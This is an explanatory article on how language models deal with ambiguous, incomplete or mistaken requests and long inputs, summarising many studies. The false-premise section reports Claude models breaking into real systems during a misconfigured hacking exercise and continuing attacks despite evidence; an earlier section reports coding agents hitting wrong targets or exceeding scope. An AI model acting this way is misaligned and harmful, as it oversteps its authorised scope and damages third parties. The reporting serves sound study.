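During training, the model sees only one continuation of each passage. If k tokens are equally likely to come next, each appears only 1/k of the time, so the model learns them more slowly at first. Each example also pushes the model towards the one token it contains. In the simplified model that Zucchet and colleagues analyse, this leaves a permanent error proportional to (k − 1)/k, a fraction that is 0 for one possible token, 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten.

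A test of the theory used generated text in which each word depended only on the previous two, with word statistics taken from a collection of children's stories, so the correct probabilities were known exactly. A small transformer was trained on 100 million tokens of this text. Among word pairs that were equally common in training, the model predicted less accurately after those with more possible continuations. As the theory predicts, enlarging the embedding helped mainly with these uncertain cases. Training on the correct probabilities instead of single examples also helped mainly with them.

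Nobody knows the correct probabilities for natural text, so Zucchet and colleagues used those of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model instead and compared a 1-billion-parameter version against them. The smaller model again did worse where more continuations were possible. This is weaker evidence, because the larger model also makes errors, presumably more of them in uncertain cases.

The curse is a good reason to distrust a model's exact probabilities for an ambiguous sentence, but it doesn't explain why an assistant gives the sentence the same reading every time. In the experiment with known probabilities, the model's predictions were too spread out because it gave some probability to words that could not come next. A model that ignores one of two readings makes the opposite mistake. The architecture can also easily represent two readings, since the ideal limit for an embedding of 4,000 numbers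 is 2,000 equally likely continuations.

### How instruction tuning narrows the spread

Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, found a likely cause by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They had each model translate ambiguous Chinese sentences into English 50 times, because an English translation can often express only one reading. One four-word phrase, for example, can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat".

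| Model | Base: cat protects owner | Base: protect the cat | Tuned: cat protects owner | Tuned: protect the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 42% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |

(The remaining translations had other meanings or were poor.) Each of the four tuned models settled on one reading, but the two smaller models chose the opposite reading to the two larger ones. Tuning did not always strengthen the reading that the base model favoured. For a phrase that can mean "all the sealed packages" or "a fully sealed package", the Qwen3-14B base model favoured the first by 70% to 24%, but its tuned version chose the second 96% of the time.

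Mo and colleagues measured the spread over a whole dataset with semantic entropy, which groups each sentence's translations by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. It is zero if all 50 translations mean the same thing and 0.69 if they divide evenly between two meanings. For ambiguous sentences, the average was 1.61 in the Qwen2.5-7B base model and 0.44 in the tuned version.

However, the base model's average spread was still 1.31 for similar but unambiguous sentences, so much of its variety is unrelated to ambiguity. Ambiguity added 0.30 to the spread in the base model and 0.06 in the tuned one, so tuning removed a lot of noise along with some genuine alternatives. The tuned models' translations also scored higher for quality on average, although the best of a base model's 50 attempts tended to beat the best of a tuned model's.

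Some sentences had a single dominant reading even for the base models. One phrase can mean either that someone protects the weak or that the weak protect someone, and at least 92% of every model's translations gave it the first reading. This narrow spread may be accurate, since people write far more often about protecting the weak. Incomplete sentences, another category in the study, increased the variety of translations less often than any other kind of ambiguity. Mo and colleagues suggest that missing information makes a sentence vague without giving it several distinct readings.

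Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found narrowing in a more controlled task with no ambiguous sentences at all. They told models to pick options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and repeated each request 200 times. To score the results they used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the target and actual shares:

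distance = ½ × Σ |actual share − target share|

If the target is 70% A and 30% B and the model always picks A, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3. A perfect match scores 0, and two distributions with no options in common score 1. The averages over five such targets were as follows.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
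| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

(The Mistral gap reflects rounding.) The base models were not reliable either, and all three missed both uneven five-option targets by a wide margin. Contrary to the trend, the tuned Llama model matched the 70–30 target better than its base model did.

Further comparisons suggest that the cause is instruction tuning rather than extra training in general. In OLMo-2, the average distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on code, but no instruction tuning, did slightly better than the base model. Jang and colleagues also took the weight changes produced by tuning and added them to a base model a quarter at a time, and the distance grew as they added more.

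One plausible explanation is the way trainers reward answers. Suppose 60% of the people who send a request mean one thing and 40% mean another, and an answer earns a point if it fits what the person meant. A model that always gives the first answer averages 0.60 points. A model that varies its answers in the same proportion averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. Rewarding single answers therefore favours always giving the likelier one, whereas next-token loss favours keeping both readings in proportion. Reward cannot fully explain the gap, because it also appears in Mistral, whose developers describe only training on example answers. Those examples may have a similar effect if each one follows a single reading.

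A model that gives a narrow range of answers may still be able to describe the alternatives. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the target distribution in a single reply, its average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it picked one option at a time. The prompt stated the distribution, which made the task easy, but describing also worked better on 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the prompt did not supply the answer. The model's estimate of how the public had responded was 0.22 away from the real results, while the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents were 0.46 away. Someone who wants to know whether a request has a second reading will probably learn more by asking for all the readings at once than by repeating the same question.

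### Reporting an ambiguity

Models have often done badly when asked directly about ambiguity. In a test using the AmbiEnt dataset, GPT-4 was asked to write out the readings of a sentence and say how each affected a related claim. Human judges accepted 32% of its answers, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76% of pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence could mean either one but also that each was the only possible reading.

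GPT-4 is now an old model, but smaller models had similar trouble two years later. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, built a dataset called AmbAdv from 40 ambiguous sentences, and expanded them to 1,529 by making small changes. One original was "The man saw the woman with the telescope", where either person may have the telescope. They made four kinds of variant:

- **Word order:** the man and the woman change places, and the sentence remains ambiguous.
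- **Synonym:** "binoculars" replaces "telescope", and the sentence remains ambiguous.
- **Random word:** "book" replaces "telescope". Nobody sees with a book, so only one reading makes sense.
- **Rhyme:** "gyroscope" replaces "telescope", with the same effect.

Four models of about 7 billion parameters had to classify sentences as ambiguous or not. On the structural examples, their accuracy ranged from 36% to 53%. Gemma scored highest only because it answered "yes" to almost everything and about half of those sentences were ambiguous. Its accuracy fell to 25% on examples based on words that sound alike, where most sentences were not ambiguous. A test of only ambiguous sentences would have hidden this bias and given Gemma a nearly perfect score. Most of the models had the most trouble with random words and rhymes.

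Karamolegkou and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations of these models. From the fifth layer on, probes at the last noun or the final punctuation mark distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous sentences with about 90% accuracy. The models therefore seem to hold relevant information that their answers do not reflect, much as Kwon found for people who wanted recognition. But all 142 sentences were variants of the telescope example, and most differed in the last noun. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising nouns for things people look through, without detecting ambiguity in general. Testing it on sentences with a different structure would show which it had learned.

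A similar doubt affects the strongest result in the Chinese study by Wu, Liu and colleagues. A small classifier trained to detect ambiguity was 95% accurate, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-R1 with its thinking mode on. But the classifier was trained on other examples from the same dataset, where the unambiguous sentences are rewrites of the ambiguous ones. Its inputs also included sentence length, so it may have partly learned to recognize rewrites.

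A model in thinking mode can find a second reading and still discard it. Mo and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a phrase that can mean either "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery". In its notes, the model listed both readings, judged the first more natural, and concluded that the phrase was unambiguous. The first reading may well be more natural, but the second is still possible. Mo and colleagues also found the reverse error, in which the model treated an abstract term like "scientific evidence" as ambiguous because people might understand it differently. Some of these failures therefore concern what the word "ambiguous" covers, and may not affect how the model handles an ordinary request.

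### The case for settling on one reading

People also settle on one reading, sometimes before they reach the end of a sentence, as the section on human misreadings describes. When nine people each had to choose one verdict on an ambiguous AmbiEnt example, their agreement was only slightly above chance. Agreement became substantial when the researchers replaced the ambiguous sentence with an unambiguous rewrite. Each person had presumably answered for one reading, though the task gave them no way to report two. When people were shown the possible readings, an average of 94% accepted every correct one. They also accepted 47% of the decoys, so some were being lenient, but people can usually see a second meaning once someone points it out.

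Instruction tuning can also make models better at finding the intended reading. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) studied uncertainty about which task a user wants done, using sentences labelled X or Y according to a hidden rule. "The duck is in the canyon" might get an X because it mentions an animal or because it mentions an outdoor place, and a reader would need more examples to tell which. With more examples, OpenAI's largest models trained on human feedback worked out the rule better than people did, and much better than a base model of the same size. The same kind of training made a smaller model worse at the task. None of the models came close to an ideal learner, which would guess until the examples settled the question and then make no mistakes.

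Users often want a direct answer. As the reward calculation above shows, if 60% of users mean one thing, always answering for that reading satisfies more of them than varying the answers in proportion would. The model should still expect both readings in proportion, though a good reply may mention only one. The other 40% of users then get an answer for a reading they didn't mean, and sending the same request again won't help them if the model always settles on the same reading.

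Whether an assistant should mention a second reading depends on how likely that reading is and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that reading a second answer takes the user ten seconds and recovering from a wrong one takes two minutes. Covering both readings then saves time on average if the less likely one has a probability above 10/120, or about 8%. If the assistant is about to send back somebody's phone, a much smaller probability would justify mentioning the other reading. So even an assistant that usually gives one answer needs a reasonable estimate of how likely the other reading is.

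*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that a single answer covering every reading tends to be long and may never state which interpretations it covers. For a database query, the readings may be impossible to combine because each can require a different table. The paper proposes giving separate answers instead, each labelled with the interpretation it assumes. The shopper could then see "a phone and computer accessories" next to "accessories for both" and choose before the assistant returns anything.

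## Incomplete or mistaken requests: asking or guessing

Someone who writes "Book me a flight to Boston" has left out the date, and careful reading will not supply it. The assistant can ask or it can guess. If one question would settle the matter, it should ask when

P(wrong guess) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of a question

Suppose a wrong guess wastes 10 minutes of the user's time and a question takes 2. If the likelier of two readings has a 70% chance of being right, acting on it wastes 0.3 × 10, or 3 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If it has an 85% chance, acting on it wastes only 1.5 minutes on average, so the assistant should act. The break-even point is a 20% chance of being wrong. If a mistake wastes 1,000 minutes, as deleting the wrong database might, the break-even point falls to 0.2%.

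The noisy-channel formula gives only the first of these quantities, the probability that a reading is wrong. Next-token training can teach a model that probability, but the training loss is the same whether a mistake would waste a minute or destroy a company's records. The model has to learn from something else how serious a mistake would be and how to act on that.

The rule also assumes that the user's answer would change what the assistant does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user must arrive helps the assistant choose between them, whereas asking which airline the user prefers only reveals something about the user.

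Sometimes the assistant can find the missing information itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. But an agent could have inferred from the project itself 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. In the paper's main example, a user asks for a module that retries payments after a timeout. The logs show that most timed-out payments have gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Asking the user wouldn't help, because the user doesn't know this. On tasks built this way, the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with full instructions.

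### Recognising a gap without asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026) tested in *Knowing but Not Showing* whether models that recognise an ambiguous question also ask for clarification. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on which of three versions is meant. Ten models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 generation, first answered the questions and then, in a second setting, judged whether each one was ambiguous. In the third setting, a behavioural analysis, another model checked whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

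Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but none asked for clarification on more than about 5% when answering.

The gap is real, but these figures probably exaggerate it. Many of the models also labeled clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a tendency to use that label. The instructions in the first setting were to answer, which discourages questions. A response that named all three actresses would also have counted as a direct answer, though it serves the user well. And a wrong answer to a trivia question does little harm, so even an ideal assistant might rarely ask.

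Su and Cardie then gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. The passages also made them more likely to judge a question unambiguous, but no better at recognising ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie think the models take retrieved text as a sign that the question has an answer. A passage about one film version of *Annie* contains an answer but may not mention the other versions.

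They suggest that training causes the gap because it rewards responses that people rate as helpful, but they did not test this. This could happen, for example, if a reward model scored each reply without regard to the rest of the conversation. A guess with a 40% chance of being right would then score 0.4 points on average, and a reply that only asks "Which version?" would score nothing. Guessing would always score higher than asking, however much harm a wrong guess did. It is unclear how much chat training works like this, since raters can also reward a good question. The incentive is easier to see in coding tests. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) point out in *ClarEval* that the usual tests run the code from a single response and give no credit for asking.

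### Agents that act on a guess

A wrong guess can do more damage when the model is an agent that changes files or runs commands. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UnderspecBench, built from 69 kinds of routine maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. Each task came in 32 wordings, 2,208 in total, while the setup behind it stayed the same. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether the change would affect a contained system or a shared one that people depend on.

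The agents worked without anyone approving their actions. Each combined a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands.

| Harness and model | Did only what was intended | Wrong target or excessive scope | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 38% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 27% | 45% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25% | 32% | 11% |
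| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 16% | 33% | 32% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 37% | 46% | 2% |

In the remaining runs, the agent neither acted nor asked a question. In 56% to 68% of the runs where an agent acted, it hit the wrong target or did more than the task required. Vague descriptions of the target did the most harm. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the actions were entirely correct. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", only 9% were entirely correct and 75% hit a wrong target. The agents had usually picked something plausible from the surrounding files.

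The agents responded far more to how vague the target was than to the harm a mistake could do. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, as the rule recommends, but they acted almost as often when the change would affect a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it was contained (65.5%). Only the wording differed between these two cases, so an agent that inspected the system would have seen the same one in both, which may have weakened the warning.

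How often a model asks also depends on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in Codex, OpenAI's harness, as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that a dedicated tool for asking the user explains the difference, but they did not isolate its effect.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, separated ambiguous information from missing information. They ran 48 tasks with five models in four harnesses, totaling 20,160 runs. With full instructions, the agents finished the task without breaking any of its rules 76.5% of the time.

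| What the instructions left unclear | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as what is off limits | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints, about as many as with full instructions, but they broke an unstated rule every time. A missing goal is obvious because it leaves the output unspecified, but a missing prohibition leaves no visible gap in the request, so there is little to prompt a question.

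Success rates for missing goals were low partly because agents got no answers to their questions during the test, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask failed. The researchers estimated that if every agent that asked had received the full instructions, success with a missing goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. Success with missing constraints would have risen only to 3.2%, so users have to state prohibitions themselves.

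In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each for 100 sessions on incomplete versions of seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-asker, but the rate alone can't establish that, because every request was missing something. Some of the gaps were harmless, so a fair judgment would depend on which gaps GPT-5.2 asked about.

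In a separate experiment on timing, they supplied the missing information at set points during a task and measured the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed. When the goal was missing, the chance was 0.40 if the agent never received it, 0.78 if it arrived 10% of the way through, and 0.39 if it arrived at 70%, because by then the agent had built too much on its guess. Supplying missing input data, such as which file to use, still helped until about halfway through. Some of these averages come from only a few tasks. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, too late to get most of the benefit of clarifying a goal.

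When only the user can answer a question, searching more is a poor substitute for asking. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested this with research questions that contain ambiguities or errors. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports that agents resolved 93.4% of the unclear points when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed immediately, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. The agents chose when to ask, so they may have searched most at the hardest points. Warning them about ambiguity raised their score for detecting it from 45.3 to 64.9 out of 100, but the share of tasks they completed correctly rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

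### Training models to ask

CLEAT trains a model on the difference that a question makes. From the same point in a conversation, the training program runs the model several times with a particular question added, which a simulated user answers, and several times without it. It then calculates

value of the question = average result after asking − average result without asking

A small second network learns to predict this value, while the model learns from the same runs how to use the answers. After training, the system asks its best question only if the predicted value is above zero. This applies the ask-or-act rule with terms estimated from results, though it accounts for the burden on the user only if the test's scoring does.

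Huang and colleagues applied CLEAT to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its accuracy rose from 65.7% to 84.0% on a test of whether it asks about incomplete instructions and proceeds with complete ones, and its score on a set of travel-planning tasks rose from 26.7% to 63.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the final result raised the travel score to 42.3% but left accuracy on the first test almost unchanged, at 66.1%. Rewarding good outcomes is therefore not always enough to teach a model when to ask, even if it can ask during training.

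Recognising that a request is incomplete or mistaken is easier than resolving the problem. The trained model cleared up every necessary point in only 35% of requests with missing information and 51% of requests with false premises. The users were simulated, and the system chose its questions from a prepared list of topics, so these results don't show how well it would do with real people.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask fewer and better questions. They rewarded it for asking about information that helps to fix software faults and that the person reporting the fault is likely to have. Some questions meet only one of these conditions. "What internal error handling logic failed?" asks about something important that the person probably can't explain, while "What URL appears in the error message?" is easy to answer but less useful. A coding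 agent fixed as many faults with this model's questions as with GPT-5's, although the model asked an average of 3.0 questions per fault and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Here too, a simulated user answered the questions.

### How people handle the same gaps

People often guess as well. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in the video game Minecraft. The builders almost never asked what an ambiguous "this" or "the previous one" referred to. They placed a block, asked "like that?" and moved it if they were wrong. They did ask about properties the instruction had left out, with questions such as "what color blocks?"

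This makes sense under the ask-or-act rule, because a misplaced block takes seconds to fix. Acting first and checking afterwards works well when the action is easy to undo, but it would be a bad strategy for an agent deleting records.

The language models in the study asked about some of the ambiguous references. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, asked relevant questions about five of the ambiguous references to objects in the scene, while the human builders asked about none. However, the prompt required the models to include a question if an instruction might be unclear, so the comparison shows what they can ask when told to, but little about what they do by default.

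Whether to ask also depends on who is speaking. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, had models build block structures from the instructions of two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Both sometimes left out a colour or a number, such as the colour in "Then stack two blocks" after "Stack three blue blocks". Pia left things out only when the obvious guess, here blue, was right. With Lisa, the obvious guess was right in only 4 of 12 such cases. The models saw the intended structure after each attempt, so they could learn how the speakers differed.

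A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and a question lost 5. A builder who is right with probability p earns 20p − 10 points on average by guessing, and 5 by asking and then building correctly. Asking therefore scores higher on average when p is below 75%. A builder who has learned how the two speakers differ should never ask Pia and should ask Lisa whenever she leaves something out.

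| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

The question counts are averages per block of 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. None of the models distinguished much between the speakers. Over all 40 instructions, these figures work out to about 225 points for Claude, 184 for GPT-5.1 and 166 for Gemini. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but scored lower because it lost points by asking questions that Pia's habits had made unnecessary. A builder who asked only Lisa and made no mistakes would have scored 340.

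In a separate experiment, the models rated their confidence instead of asking questions. GPT-5.1's confidence fell more with Lisa than either of the other models' did, so it could detect that Lisa was unreliable even though it never asked her anything. This resembles the gap Su and Cardie found. The low rate of asking is not fixed, since models asked about almost every incomplete instruction in a pilot where questions carried no penalty.

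Human builders asked questions on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. Their overall rate isn't comparable with the models' because these figures cover only the half of the participants who asked at least one question, and those participants lost no points for asking and received no answers. But they still adjusted to the speaker, even though they had nothing to gain by doing so.

### When the request contains a false premise

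A request can also state something untrue. In the tests of research agents, factual errors were the easiest problems to detect, because the search results contradicted them. But a model can explain a contradiction away. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses cases in which Claude models did this during exercises where they had to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret information. They were told that this was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

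Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its notes that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic then showed each tool's output to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to take the output as a sign of a real system. The model therefore read the same text differently when it followed the false premise and hours of earlier notes.

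A premise can reasonably have some influence. Suppose the instructions make a simulation 99% likely, and each new piece of evidence is ten times as probable on the real internet. After two independent pieces the odds are about even, and after three they favour the real internet by about 10 to 1. But if a reader assumes that the simulation would imitate the internet perfectly, every piece of evidence is equally probable either way and the odds never change. An internal research model came close to reasoning this way. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later corrected this mistake and stopped the attack it was carrying out, but in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from earlier points, it continued the attack.

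Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and could be reached from the exercise network. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope, and the model almost never questioned its assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

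Misreading explains only part of what Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly acted as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points it had noted that its next step would work whether the system was real or simulated. That is a reason to expect the step to succeed, but it leaves out the harm to other people if the system is real. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

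## Long inputs: position, length and competing text

After hours of work, a coding agent may have hundreds of thousands of tokens in its context, including the one sentence in which the user said what not to delete. The noisy-channel formula assumes that this sentence enters the calculation. In a language model, whether it does depends largely on attention, the part of the network that carries information from one token to another.

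### Attention as a fixed budget

When a model processes a token, it gives that token and every earlier one a score s, which is higher the more relevant the token seems. The softmax formula then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

The sum runs over all the tokens in view, so the weights always add up to 1, and one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The model uses the weights to average the information held at those tokens. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, and repeats the process in every layer.

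Suppose one relevant token scores 12 and the irrelevant ones score 0. Since e^12 is about 163,000 and e^0 is 1, the relevant token gets the following share of the budget.

| Other tokens | Share of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000, all scoring 0 | 99% |
| 10,000, all scoring 0 | 94% |
| 1,000,000, all scoring 0 | 14% |
| 1,000, ten of them scoring 12 | 9% |

In this calculation, ten lookalikes take more attention from the relevant token than a million irrelevant tokens do. A model can offset length fairly easily, because with ten times as many irrelevant tokens, the relevant token needs a score only 2.3 points higher (ln 10) to keep the same share. Raising the score doesn't help against a lookalike whose score rises too, so the network has to find some difference between the two. Real irrelevant tokens don't all score 0, and a model has many heads, so the arithmetic is only a guide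 to what might go wrong.

### Why position matters

The best-known problem with long inputs is that a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant text is. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was usually highest when the passage came first or last and lowest when it was in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle, its accuracy could fall below 56.1%.

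"Lost in the Middle" also tested whether models could find the value paired with a random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, but several other models missed pairs in the middle. Putting the question both before and after the list nearly solved the lookup task, but doing the same with passages barely changed how well models answered questions about them.

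The U-shape is not universal. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input. On long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

#### The attention mask

The architecture is part of the explanation. A model that predicts the next token must not have access to it in advance, so a mask limits each token's attention to itself and earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this mask favours the start of the text, and that the effect grows with more layers.

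An example with three tokens shows why. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three, and the second is half made up of the first. When the second layer averages the three tokens again, the first contributes to the third both directly and through the second. After enough layers, the third token is made up almost entirely of the first.

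Models also have residual connections, which carry each token's own information forward alongside what attention adds. If half of each token's information comes through these connections, the last token recovers and the middle one does worst.

| Makeup of the third token | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
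| Two layers, half carried forward | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works this out for long texts. With attention alone and H layers, the influence of a token at relative position x, where 0 is the start and 1 the end, is

influence = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

Influence averages 1 over all positions. With three layers, a token 1% of the way through the input has an influence of 10.6, and one halfway through has 0.24. Residual connections add a spike in influence at the very end.

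Chowdhury checked this on a small 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights by measuring how much a slight change to each input token would alter the final state. The U-shape was present before training. The most influential positions had about 100 times the influence of the least influential, compared with about 1,000 times in the trained version.

This measures influence, not accuracy. A trained model can still learn to give a middle token a high score when that token matters. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) concludes that the mask and the residual connections can each favour one end, but that neither alone forces a U-shape. Position encoding also matters, because common methods weaken attention with distance. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues,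 2026) finds that the mask, residual connections and position encoding together often produce a U-shape.

#### What training asks the model to retrieve

Training data can create the same pattern. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item among eight. A U-shape appeared when the match was always first or last in training, but not when it was equally likely to be in any position.

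Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a later paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, produced U-shaped recall without putting the answers at both ends. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, which makes every position equally important. Another was to repeat only the last one to seven items. Models trained on the first task tended to start from the beginning of the list, and those trained on the second did best with the most recent items. Both GPT-2 models had U-shaped recall when trained on the combined tasks. The larger Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now began from either end.

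Predicting ordinary text plausibly involves a similar mixture of demands, since the next word usually depends on the last few words but sometimes on a name from many pages earlier. The experiment shows that such a mixture can produce a U-shape, but nobody has measured the mixture in real training data, so the experiment doesn't establish that it causes the U-shape in chatbots.

Salvatore and colleagues compare the U-shaped curve in models with human memory, since people who hear a list of words also recall the first and last ones best. Some psychologists regard this as a sensible adaptation, because recent information is more likely to be needed again, and starting from the beginning is a good strategy when any item might be needed. On this view, the U-shape in models is a response to the tasks they had to perform and not simply a loss of information. The parallel is in the demands and the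 resulting curve, and doesn't mean that people and transformers store lists in the same way.

The architecture still matters. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, favoured the start of the list after training on whole-list recall, but T5, a transformer whose encoder can look in both directions, did not. In the left-to-right transformers, the first token also tends to become an attention sink, receiving much of the attention despite carrying little meaning. When the researchers disrupted the layers that had strong sinks, the advantage of early items disappeared and whole-list recall got worse, but recall of the last few items hardly changed.

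If training helps to create the bias, different training should reduce it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a version of Mistral-7B trained on questions whose answers depended on passages of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This training removed much of the drop in performance on material in the middle of the input. Training can therefore largely override the tendency that the mask creates.

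### Is length itself the problem?

Adding text to an input makes it longer and also gives the model more material to confuse with the information it needs. Two studies try to separate these effects and reach nearly opposite conclusions.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler between the facts and the question in each problem. They checked separately whether the model could recite both parts word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 questions from the MMLU test perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

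The filler in that test was essays, which might have been distracting, so the researchers replaced it with spaces. Accuracy still fell. In one example, the model had to work out x3 from "x1=100", "x2=x1" and "x3=x2+46". After 25,000 spaces, it correctly gave x2 as 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2. Finally, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the facts and the question the same distance apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, the two open models' accuracy fell by 8 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task.

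Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, used a simpler task. A sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" appears somewhere in the text, and the model has to supply the code at the end. Liu surrounded that sentence with either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or sentences in the same form about codes for other things and sometimes for the river too.

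Neutral filler barely lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at least 96% even with 32,000 tokens of it. With competing sentences at the same positions, the model scored between 11% and 21% on inputs of 8,000 tokens or more. Nearly all of the drop came from sentences that gave the river a different code, and competing sentences about other things had very little effect. Liu could separate these two effects only in the shorter texts.

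| | Du and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and three closed ones for some tests | Five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters |
| Main task | Solving arithmetic, mathematics, exam and coding problems | Looking up a code |
| Filler with no relevant content | Spaces or hidden tokens | Random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence |
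| Effect of that filler | Open models lost accuracy on every task | Almost none in four of the five models |

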